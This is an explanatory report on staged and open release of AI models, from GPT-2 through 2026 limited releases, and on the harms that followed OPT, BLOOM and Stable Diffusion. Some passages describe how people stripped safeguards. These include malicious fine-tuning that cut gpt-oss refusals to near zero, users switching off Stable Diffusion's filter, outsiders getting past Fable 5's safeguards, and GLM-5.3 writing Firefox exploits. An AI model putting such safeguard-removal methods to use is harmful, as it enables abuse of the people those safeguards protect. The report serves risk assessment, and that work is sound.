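Releasing smaller models first cannot reveal abilities that appear only at larger sizes. GPT-3 versions no bigger than GPT-2 got almost no three-digit sums right, while the largest got most of them. GPT-2's staged release took nine months and covered a 12-fold range of sizes, but OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was 116 times as large as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI could not have learned from people's use of the 124-million-parameter model that the 175-billion-parameter one would do arithmetic.

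Techniques for drawing out a model's abilities can also fail on small models and work on large ones. Putting worked examples in the prompt tripled the largest GPT model's score on maths problems but lowered the score of a GPT model about the size of OpenAI's May release. Someone who had tried the method on an early, small release would reasonably have dropped it.

Staging by users avoids this, because the first users get the model that everyone will eventually get. What they find will be true of the final release unless the developer changes the model in between. If the developer hosts the model, it can also restrict access again after widening it. Because OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, it could not have withdrawn the May release, though it could have cancelled the November one.

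Staging by size still has two advantages. Releasing a weak model first limits the damage if the developer has misjudged the risk, even if nobody learns anything from the release. Publishing the weights also lets outsiders fine-tune the model, which reveals uses that a hosted service may not. The Middlebury researchers could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda without OpenAI approving each experiment, whereas GPT-3's first users could only change their prompts.

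### GPT-3's private beta

OpenAI staged GPT-3's release by user rather than by model size. In June 2020 it opened its API as a private beta, a trial for approved users. Its first partners included the search company Algolia, the study-card company Quizlet, the forum site Reddit and the Middlebury researchers. OpenAI (2020) said it kept the weights because selling access would pay for its research, few others could afford to run such a large model, and it could respond to misuse. Because it was hard to predict how people would use the model, OpenAI thought it safer to widen access gradually than to publish a model whose access it could not adjust later.

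That is nearly the whole argument for user staging, which assumes that the developer doesn't know what its model will do in other people's hands. Unlike the GPT-2 plan, user staging did not depend on forecasting from one model to another. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, which it acknowledged, but the safety argument doesn't depend on that.

The beta worked as intended. OpenAI learned from it that GPT-3 could write web pages in JavaScript. OpenAI could also see misuse it had not planned for, because the text passed through its own servers.

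OpenAI reviewed every application before it went live. It asked who the end users would be and how open-ended the product was, since a product that lets anyone generate unlimited text from any prompt is the easiest to misuse. Tightly controlled products leave users little room to misuse GPT-3, but also little room to discover what it can do. A beta limited to such products would have been safer, but OpenAI would have learned much less from it. People who could type whatever they liked made most of the surprising discoveries of 2020.

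The beta also grew quickly. By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), tens of thousands of developers were using the API and more than 300 applications ran on it, producing 4.5 billion words a day. In November 2021, 17 months after the launch, OpenAI ended the waitlist for developers in supported countries. OpenAI (2021) attributed this to progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter and monitoring for misuse. It did not claim to have discovered all of GPT-3's capabilities.

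Users noticed in 2020 that step-by-step prompting helped, but nobody measured the full gain until after the waitlist had ended. Tens of thousands of developers had access for much of that time. So even a long beta with many users can miss the size of an ability that some of them have already seen.

In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) argued that keeping its models on its own servers had let it deal with risks it discovered only after release. Its example was an operation with Microsoft against state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI could not have seen them. OpenAI is right about this case, but it sells hosted models and was writing to officials who were considering rules for models with public weights.

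### The recommendations of June 2022

In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published *Best practices for deploying language models*. It recommended that providers publish rules against misuse and enforce them with usage limits, content filters, approval of applications and monitoring. It also advised providers to evaluate their models thoroughly and document known weaknesses. It also called on them to build diverse teams, give decent conditions to the workers who review outputs, and report publicly what they learn about safety and misuse.

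Anthropic, Google and Microsoft gave statements of support. Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's centre for research on foundation models, called it a first step and said the legitimacy of the process matters as well as the result.

The advice came from the companies' experience running APIs. They hoped it would also be useful for openly published models, but nobody can limit or monitor how often someone runs a downloaded model. The text recommends approving applications before they go live, but it never mentions staged release or discusses how many people should get a model first, how long to wait, or what findings should stop a wider release. After two years of experience with GPT-3, the companies had agreed on a list of controls but not on a rule for moving from one stage to the next.

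### Limited releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, with no plan to release it to everyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting a problem.

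Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI had suggested this order in its 2024 submission, comparing it to how security researchers keep a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. Willison (2026), an independent programmer with no part in the project, agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

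OpenAI staged GPT-2's release in 2019 to find out whether the model was dangerous, whereas Anthropic already believed that Mythos Preview was dangerous and staged its release to give others time to prepare. The preparation was also more concrete than in 2019, when the main technical defence on offer was a detector that OpenAI thought too weak to use alone. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, with many using the model to write the repairs.

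Like OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic expected the delay to be useful for only a limited time, because it thought many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On 2 June it wrote that no developer it knew of, including itself, had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5, a later model of the same class, to the public with new safeguards.

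OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September, releasing the model widely but limiting its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

Google's first stage for Gemini 4 Argon was much shorter. Google announced the model on 30 September 2026 and began with a small group working on cyber defence. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported that Google would widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough. A programme called Fairwind vetted the organisations, and Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that they could not share or resell their access. On 13 October, 13 days after the announcement, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026,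 *Gemini 4 Argon*), though only paying consumers got access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

| Release | First users of the full abilities | Time until wider release | What the wider public got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Approved companies, developers and researchers | 17 months | The same family of models, with filters and rules |
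| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | 9 weeks | Fable 5, a later model with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | A small group of testers | Days | The model without its full hacking abilities |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | Vetted cyber defenders and other partners | 13 days | The model, for paying users |

Thirteen days is enough to catch a serious fault that many testers would run into, but it is very little time for the kind of study staged release was invented for. Solaiman estimated in 2023 that substantial research on a model's effects in society takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. The results Digital Trends reports from Argon's early use are about its value, such as a rise of more than 35% in the code that Google's AI agents submitted.

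Anthropic has since made its staged release a standing arrangement. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Vetted security teams and biologists get Mythos 5.2, while everyone else gets Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work. The two perform similarly on most tasks. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to the safeguards. The public can therefore still discover most of what the model can do, but only vetted users and people who get past the safeguards can discover the blocked abilities.

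### What a small trusted group finds

Trusted users bring things that a developer's testers lack, above all their own real work. Anthropic's staff could run Mythos Preview on public code, but a bank or a phone company could run it on private systems that no outsider had seen. The partners also found that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the slow part of security work, because the model found flaws faster than people could deal with them. No test of the model would have shown this, and it matters a great deal for deciding when to widen access.

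Anthropic had chosen security specialists because it already knew the model could find flaws, so their work mostly confirmed a known ability on a larger scale. Whether a group finds an ability depends on whether anyone in it would think to look. Suppose one user in 10,000 would try a particular unexpected use. The chance that a group includes such a person is about 0.5% for 50 people, 2% for 200 and 95% for 30,000. But if each of 50 security specialists has a 1 in 20 chance of noticing a certain hacking ability, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of them will. A small group of experts is therefore well suited to examining a suspected danger, but it is likely to miss one that nobody suspected.

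Glasswing's history fits this. When Anthropic added a second group to the project, it noted that the first had under-represented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Those gaps were within cybersecurity, the project's field. The project had no particular reason to include people from unrelated fields, such as chess players or novelists.

Developers also choose trusted users who won't behave like criminals, so the early stages of a release can miss criminal uses. OpenAI learned about bulk advertising for dubious medical products when customers broke its rules, and any sensible vetting process would have kept those customers out of the early stages. A trusted group also doesn't necessarily test the safeguards that the public will face. The Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for its hacking abilities, so their two months of work could reveal little about how well Fable 5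 would refuse the same requests. Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was one of those partners, found the way round Fable 5's safeguards within days of its public release.

Whoever picks the first users shapes what they find. When OpenAI opened an academic programme for GPT-3, tens of thousands of people applied. OpenAI began with a very small number of them and gave priority to work on fairness and representation, a reasonable choice that made other discoveries less likely. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2021 that early users may also keep quiet about embarrassing results for fear of losing access. They proposed that a neutral board or government auditors choose who gets a model early, so that the group covers a wider range of uses and can criticise the developer safely. They accepted that even then a staged release might not reveal every use. Five years later, Anthropic and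 Google were still choosing their own first users.

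## What followed the open releases of OPT-175B, BLOOM and Stable Diffusion?

After GPT-2, OpenAI kept its largest language models on its own servers. In 2022, three other groups gave outsiders the weights of their models. In May, Meta sent the language model OPT-175B to researchers who applied for it. BigScience, an open research collaboration, published the language model BLOOM in July, and the company Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion in August. Each group ran tests or trials before release, but within months people had extended all three models beyond what those tests and trials covered. Only Stable Diffusion led to a large amount of documented misuse.

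### OPT-175B: weights on request

Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3 in number of weights and, roughly, in scores. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) argued that only a few rich laboratories could study models of this size, which slowed work on bias and toxic language. Meta let anyone download the smaller versions, which eventually went up to 66 billion weights. Only researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could get the largest, and they had to apply.

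Meta staff checked each application for access to OPT-175B by hand and favoured people with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed plan. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022) reports that more than 4,500 people and institutions had applied by 26 July. Meta had approved 668, including about 300 universities.

Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) allowed non-commercial research only and banned military use, surveillance and biometric processing. Any breach ended the licence automatically, and Meta could also end it at any time. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) explained that they thought the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and wanted researchers to measure the model's limits before companies built on it. They also hoped to save others the energy needed to train a copy. They estimated OPT-175B's emissions at 75 tons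 of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with about 500 for GPT-3.

Meta also published its training log. Over two months the team had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and swap out more than 100 machines. Lockwood calculated from the log that the training job was running only 52% to 59% of the time. A researcher told IEEE Spectrum that the log was unprecedented as far as he knew, but that giving access to the model only on request "falls short of truly open".

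Before release, Zhang and colleagues tested OPT on 16 standard language tasks, reusing OpenAI's prompts and test design where they could. OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of them. The researchers doubted OpenAI's result on Word in Context, a task on which a user later got GPT-3 to score well above chance. OpenAI's paper listed a score of 0%, although each question has only two possible answers. A model that gets every such question wrong would get every one right if its answers were swapped, so the zero probably reflects a fault in the test.

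The researchers also tested OPT for harmful language. The model continued 10,000 prompts 25 times each and produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. On a test of social stereotypes, it scored 69.5 to GPT-3's 67.2, where a higher score means more bias. The researchers suspected that the cause was the large share of Reddit discussions in the training data. They added no safeguards because they aimed to replicate GPT-3, and they warned that prompts that provoke toxic replies are trivial to find. None of the tests measured how much OPT could help a fraudster or propagandist.

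OPT's developers named following instructions as one ability that someone might add to the model. OPT handled direct instructions badly, often writing a conversation that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. The developers suggested that further training like InstructGPT's might fix this.

### BLOOM: public weights and 13 banned uses

More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered for BigScience, which trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The model has 176 billion parameters and learned from text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) presented it as a way for universities, non-profits and small companies to study a kind of model that only a few industrial labs could fully access.

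Anyone could download BLOOM. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) explained in *Social Context of LLMs* that BigScience wanted people who speak the model's languages to be able to examine it, wherever they lived or worked. Screening applicants, as Meta did for OPT-175B, would have made that harder.

BigScience first considered a non-commercial licence like Meta's, but decided that "commercial" was hard to define and often had little to do with whether a use was harmful. BigScience (2022) instead wrote a licence that allows commercial use but bans 13 kinds of use, including harassment, impersonation, medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. The last ban would rule out any real use of the predictions Anthropic had tested on defendants in Florida. Anyone who shares the model must pass on these restrictions, which also cover models trained on BLOOM's output.

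In the licence, BigScience reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but it had no practical way to restrict a file on someone else's computer. On the discussion page *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, one user also raised a serious concern about a clause that requires people who generate and spread content to disclose that a machine wrote it.

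BigScience planned to test BLOOM during and after the last phase of training, and published its main results in the paper *BLOOM* (2022) in November, four months after releasing the weights. The tests used prompts that people had written before the release and had not refined by trying them on a model. The team wanted to show what a new user could expect, and thought that best-case scores were harder to reproduce. For a release decision, scores from unrefined prompts give only a weak lower bound on what the model can do.

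In one of BigScience's own translation tests, BLOOM's BLEU score rose from 5.7 to 37.6 out of 100 without any change to the weights. The team gave BLOOM one sample translation, then lines of dialogue to translate from English into French. BLOOM translated the lines but then kept writing, repeating the pattern of the prompt. The score rose when a few lines of code cut off the extra text.

Better prompts helped less on other tasks. BLOOM's average score on several language-understanding tests was close to chance. The best prompts did better, but the team attributed most of the difference to luck. Jernite and colleagues similarly cautioned that tests for bias could expose the worst cases but could never guarantee that a bias was absent.

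### Stable Diffusion: a trial of less than two weeks

Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. Stability AI offered the weights to researchers first, and its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that more than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day. Just over 1,000 researchers got the code, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Less than two weeks later, on 22 August, Stability AI released it to the public. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, considered this public release the crucial difference from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, which stayed on OpenAI's servers.

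The weights leaked before the public release, and users of the forum 4chan made nude images with them, ActuIA reports.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards. One was a licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which permits commercial use and makes users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. It came out of the same effort as BLOOM's licence. That month, Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* adapted BLOOM's licence for models of any kind, including image generators.

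The other was a filter that came with the software, which checked each finished picture and removed those it classified as unwanted. It was on by default, but users could adjust it or switch it off because they ran the software themselves. The filter did not change the model's weights, so the model could still make every image that the filter removed.

Neither announcement gives a test result for misuse. Stability AI wrote that it had used data from the beta to prepare the release, and at 1.7 million images a day it would have seen what people ask for. But the beta testers used the company's own service and could not retrain the model, and retraining turned out to matter most.

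### What instruction training added to the language models

BigScience made an improved version of BLOOM, called BLOOMZ, by fine-tuning it on 83 datasets covering 16 kinds of task, with the examples rewritten as prompts with answers. The fine-tuning used 13 billion tokens, or 3.6% of the 366 billion used in pre-training, and performance stopped improving after 1 to 6 billion (0.3% to 1.6%).

Before this training, BLOOM scored close to chance on several tasks when its prompt included no examples. It got about 33% when asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and about 50% on two-choice questions about what a pronoun refers to or how a story continues. BLOOMZ did much better on all of these tasks, although BigScience had kept them out of its training. A tester who had only prompted the original model, without examples, would have reported that it could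 not do these tasks.

The same training made the model slightly worse at programming. BigScience used the 164 problems that OpenAI had written for Codex.

| Attempts allowed per problem | BLOOM solved | BLOOMZ solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.5% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 32.2% | 26.5% |
| 100 | 55.5% | 48.4% |

BigScience thought BLOOMZ did worse than the original BLOOM at programming because the new training data contained very little plain code to complete. Testing only BLOOMZ would therefore have understated what people could do with the original weights, at least in programming.

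In December 2022 researchers at Meta did the same for OPT, fine-tuning it on about 2,000 tasks from eight existing benchmarks to make OPT-IML. Without examples in the prompt, the average score on 14 standard tasks rose by about 6 to 7 percentage points for both the 30-billion-parameter and the 175-billion-parameter versions. With 32 examples in the prompt, the smaller model still gained clearly but the larger one gained less, which fits the idea that examples and instruction training partly do the same job. The improvement came seven months after Zhang and colleagues had suggested it, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware could have made it.

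### DreamBooth, LoRA and ControlNet

Stable Diffusion could not draw a particular person's dog if that dog was not in its training data. DreamBooth, a method published three days after the model's public release, solved this problem. Researchers at Google and Boston University fine-tuned an image generator on three to five photographs of one subject and tied the subject to a rare word, which users could then use in any prompt to generate pictures of it. At the same time, they trained the model on its own pictures of other dogs so that it would not draw every dog as the new one.

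They developed the method mainly on Imagen, a Google model that the public could not download. Programmers soon applied it to Stable Diffusion, whose weights were public. Training took about five minutes on one data-centre chip.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, made such additions small enough to share easily. Microsoft researchers had invented it in 2021 for language models. A network stores its weights in large tables, and ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in them. LoRA leaves a table *W* as it is and adds a learned correction *BA*, the product of two smaller tables. If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers. If *B* is 1,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 1,000, together they hold 16,000, or 1.6% as many.

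By early 2023 people were using LoRA to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on home graphics cards. The resulting files took up a few megabytes, while the full model took several gigabytes. One person could train a file that added a face or a drawing style, and thousands of others could download it and use it with their own copy of the model.

ControlNet, which three Stanford researchers published in February 2023, let users control the layout of an image with a sketch, a depth map or an outline of a person's pose. The researchers froze the original model and trained a copy of part of it. They connected the two through layers whose weights start at zero, so the copy has no effect at first and training cannot damage what the model already does.

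Researchers trained a ControlNet on 200,000 images for five days, using a single consumer graphics card. Stability AI had trained its own depth-guided model on more than 12 million images, using a large cluster of chips. Twelve people tried to tell the two models' pictures apart and were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

A longer search for prompts would not have found any of these capabilities, because the original weights contain neither a private person's face nor the ability to interpret a depth map. But adding each one took minutes or days on one machine, while training the original model took a month on Stability AI's cluster of 4,000 chips. Each therefore counts as something the released model could feasibly do.

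### Sexual images of real people and of children

Stability AI knew that Stable Diffusion could make sexual images, which is partly why it shipped a filter. Critics had also warned about fake pictures of public figures before the public release. Fine-tuning added the ability to depict almost anyone, including private people whose pictures weren't in the model's training data.

Graphika, a company that studies online networks, reported in December 2023 that 34 services offering fake nude images had drawn more than 24 million visitors that September. It attributed their growth largely to openly available image models. The visitor count doesn't measure how many images were made, and some of the services may have used other software.

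In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute reported that nearly 35,000 add-on models people had made to depict particular individuals were available for download, with almost 15 million downloads since late 2022. About 96% of them depicted women. The count includes add-ons for more than one family of image model. Many of the descriptions pointed to sexual use, though some people will have made harmless pictures with them.

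In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds sexual images of children online and has them taken down, investigated a single dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 they thought most likely to be criminal and found that 2,978 broke British law, including 2,562 so realistic that the law treats them like photographs. The charity stressed that people could make such images offline on their own computers undetected, so the count covers only what users chose to post.

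Part of the problem came from the training data. Stability AI had trained the model on a selection from LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that it suspected led to sexual images of children, and outside experts confirmed 1,008. This doesn't prove that those images gave the model the ability to generate such material, since a model can combine what it has learned about children and about adult nudity. The finding does show that a developer could have looked for a danger in the data before training.

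Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, which it released in November 2022. Many users complained that the new version was worse at drawing people and kept using the old one.

### Why the language models brought less misuse

OPT-175B and BLOOM did not lead to a wave of documented harm comparable to the one that followed Stable Diffusion. This is limited evidence that they did less harm, because neither Meta nor BigScience could see what people did with their copies. However, the problems with Stable Diffusion became known without any need to monitor its users.

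| | OPT-175B | BLOOM | Stable Diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware to run it in 2022 | 16 data-centre graphics chips | 16 graphics chips in BigScience's own trial | One consumer graphics card |
| Main hosted rival | GPT-3, about as good, and InstructGPT | The same | DALL-E 2, with filters on public figures and toxic content |
| Form of the output | Text | Text | Pictures |

Someone who wanted fluent text in 2022 had little reason to choose OPT-175B or BLOOM. BLOOM was about as accurate in English as the original GPT-3, which was already two years old, and less accurate than InstructGPT, which customers could pay to use by the word. The marginal risk of publishing BLOOM was therefore small. Stable Diffusion also had a strong competitor, but the competitor blocked many of the images that misusers wanted.

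Few people could run the large language models. At two bytes per weight, BLOOM's 176 billion weights fill 352 gigabytes of memory, about 50 times the 6.9 gigabytes that Stable Diffusion needed. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because Meta and BigScience also published small versions that fit on a home computer. These were much less capable. The BLOOM version with 7.1 billion weights solved 7.7% of the programming problems at the first attempt, half as many as the full model.

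When people did misuse open language models, they often chose small ones. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion weights, on posts from 4chan, then used bots to publish more than 30,000 of its messages there. In 2023 the security company SlashNext reported on WormGPT, a service sold to criminals for writing fraudulent emails, which was apparently also based on GPT-J.

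Images and text also do harm differently. A single sexual image of a real person harms that person as soon as somebody shares it, even if nobody believes it is genuine. A misleading article does little harm until many people read it and some believe it, and its author could have written it by hand. Investigators can also count images more easily, because they can often recognise an AI-generated picture, while a spam email from BLOOM looks like any other spam. Some of the gap between the models may therefore come from differences in detection.

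Three releases are too few to say how much each of these explanations contributes, but quality and cost are the ones that weaken over time. In October 2022 researchers introduced GPTQ, which stores each weight in 3 or 4 bits instead of the usual 16, and demonstrated it on OPT and BLOOM. At 3 bits, 175 billion weights take up about 66 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. Within six months of OPT's release, outsiders needed one chip to run the model instead of 16.

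### What researchers gained

GPTQ also shows the benefits of open release, since nobody can compress the weights of a model they can reach only through an API. Meta's list of projects for OPT-175B includes protein design, proofs in mathematical logic, content moderation and translation for languages with little written text. These were plans from people's applications for access, so they show demand for the model but give little evidence of the results.

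The open release of Stable Diffusion let outsiders find faults that its developers had not reported. In early 2023 a team including researchers from Google and DeepMind used the model to generate 175 million images from the captions of pictures that appeared many times in its training data. They found about 100 near-copies of the originals, including photographs of real people. This discovery also came after release, but it was useful to anyone whose photograph was in the data. A hosted service would probably have blocked that many requests or charged heavily for them.

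Meta's arrangement shows that some of these gains don't require publishing a model to everyone. Approved researchers at 668 institutions had the full weights of OPT-175B within three months, under a licence that Meta could end. But requiring approval would have excluded many of the people who made Stable Diffusion more useful. Independent programmers did much of the work of adapting DreamBooth and LoRA to it, and they might have had no publications to link to or institutional email address.

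## Does the impossibility of recalling weights settle whether to publish them?

When people fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people, Stability AI could not take back the copies they were using. Cases like this support an argument against publishing the weights of the strongest models, or at least against publishing them straight away:

1. A developer that publishes weights cannot recall them.
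2. When it publishes them, nobody knows everything the model can do.
3. Some of the abilities that people find or add later could be dangerous.
4. The decision to publish therefore has to allow for what the model may become, as well as for what it did in tests.

A developer could accept every step of the argument and still publish the weights if it thought the danger was small compared with the benefits.

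### Where the argument comes from

OpenAI briefly argued that released weights can't be recalled in June 2020, when it explained why it would sell access to GPT-3 and keep the weights private. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the argument in much more detail in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), where they wrote that publishing weights has no "undo" function. People who want to exploit a flaw in a published model have good reason not to install a corrected version.

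Seger and colleagues also explained why tests of a published model go out of date. Anyone can remove the safeguards, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune the model without supervision, so what the developer found before publishing the weights may no longer hold. They conceded that a hosted model may also have undiscovered capabilities, but people can retrain a published model in ways the developer has no chance to test beforehand.

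In 2023 they wrote that open release had so far brought large net benefits, and that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to cause the most extreme harms. They expected some models in the near future to be too risky to publish at first, but thought these might become safe to publish later, as society prepared for them.

People who favour open release also accept that it is permanent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues at length for the benefits of open models and still calls the release of weights irreversible. Supporters and opponents of open release disagree about the other steps in the argument.

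Z.ai, a Chinese company, published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In August it announced GLM-5.3, built on the same base model, and *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain to further training after the main run. The new version scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. So one more round of training could have turned the weights that anyone could download in June into a much better hacking model. An outsider would have needed Z.ai's methods and perhaps a great deal of compute, which rules out most people but probably not a government.

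Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, and then published them. About two months later, in an experiment listed in *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser. The fixes' code was already public, but they had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 used them to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, each needing only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

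Z.ai had already published GLM-5.3's scores at this kind of work, so the experiment showed a new use for a known ability. A company that had kept the weights private could have responded by blocking such requests, but Z.ai can block them only on its own servers.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer must choose between publishing a model's weights now and hosting the model on its own servers for a while first. Let *p* be the chance that somebody finds a dangerous ability in the model. *H* is the harm that would follow if the weights were public, and *h* is the smaller harm that would follow if the developer still hosted the model and could respond. *D* is the benefit people lose while they wait for the weights.

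Publishing now brings an expected harm of *p* × *H*. Waiting brings an expected harm of *p* × *h*, plus a loss of *D* from the delay. Waiting is therefore better when *p* × (*H* − *h*) is greater than *D*.

Suppose *p* = 2%, *H* = 1,000, *h* = 100 and *D* = 10. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Waiting avoids an expected harm of 0.02 × (1,000 − 100) = 18 at a loss of 10, so the developer should wait. If 60% of the harm would come through other models anyway, waiting avoids only 40% of 18, or 7.2, which is less than 10, so the developer should publish.

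| Assumptions (all numbers invented) | Expected harm avoided by waiting | Benefit lost by waiting | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting numbers | 18 | 10 | Wait |
| 60% of the harm would come through other models anyway | 7.2 | 10 | Publish |
| 60% of the harm and 60% of the benefit would come through other models anyway | 7.2 | 4 | Wait |
| Only half of the dangerous abilities come to light during the wait | 9 | 10 | Publish |
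| 60% of the harm would come through other models anyway, but *H* and *h* are five times as large | 36 | 10 | Wait |

The gap between *H* and *h* represents irreversibility in the calculation. If a developer could recall weights, *H* would fall to about *h*, and there would be little reason to wait. Because weights can't be recalled, the gap is a reason to wait, but other considerations can outweigh it.

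If a rival's published model can do most of the harm that a new model could, it can probably do most of the good as well. A developer that lowers its estimate of the added harm for this reason should also lower its estimate of the added benefit. A company's private gains from publishing, such as customers and reputation, don't shrink in the same way, so companies may publish when everyone would be better off if they all waited.

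The fourth row is about what happens during the wait. A developer that hosts a model for a month, finds nothing and then publishes it has ruled out only the dangers that would have come to light in that month. A longer wait reveals more dangers but has greater downsides.

Nobody has measured *p*. With the starting numbers, waiting is better whenever *p* is above about 1.1% (10 divided by 900), and the clean record of past releases is too short to show whether *p* is above that threshold. People who disagree about publishing may therefore agree on the logic but start from different guesses about *p*.

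### Counting only the harm a release adds

The best-known objection is that critics of open models often count harm that would happen anyway. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add. They examined seven commonly feared kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons, cyberattacks, scams and sexual images made without consent, and found that earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk of most of them.

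This finding is about the studies, and it leaves the size of the risk open. Kapoor and colleagues did think the marginal risk was low in some cases where earlier technology offered evidence, such as the automated detection of software flaws. They also expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. Two years later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public largely because it was so good at finding such flaws. The method may still be right even though one of its 2024 results now looks out of date.

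How much a release adds depends on what it is compared with. A policy brief summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) names two possible baselines, closed models and technologies that already exist. A new open model may add little to what a paying customer can do with a hosted model, but it may add a lot for a criminal whose account the host would close, or for someone whose requests the host's filters would block.

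The argument is also much better when a company publishes a model weaker than several others already available, because most of the harm that model could do is possible without it. The strongest open model in a field, as Z.ai claimed GLM-5.3 was in coding, has no equally good open substitute.

### Testing the model that an attacker would make

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker can retrain. They therefore trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

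They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero and left its general abilities about the same. They then trained versions for biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and for hacking, with a command line and 264 practice challenges.

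The comparison models were OpenAI's hosted model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety rules at which a model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes.

In biology, the training helped substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and it fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

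The training barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose, but within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals didn't help because the original model had never refused the hacking tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to avoid notice on a live system.

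OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, and the company published the weights.

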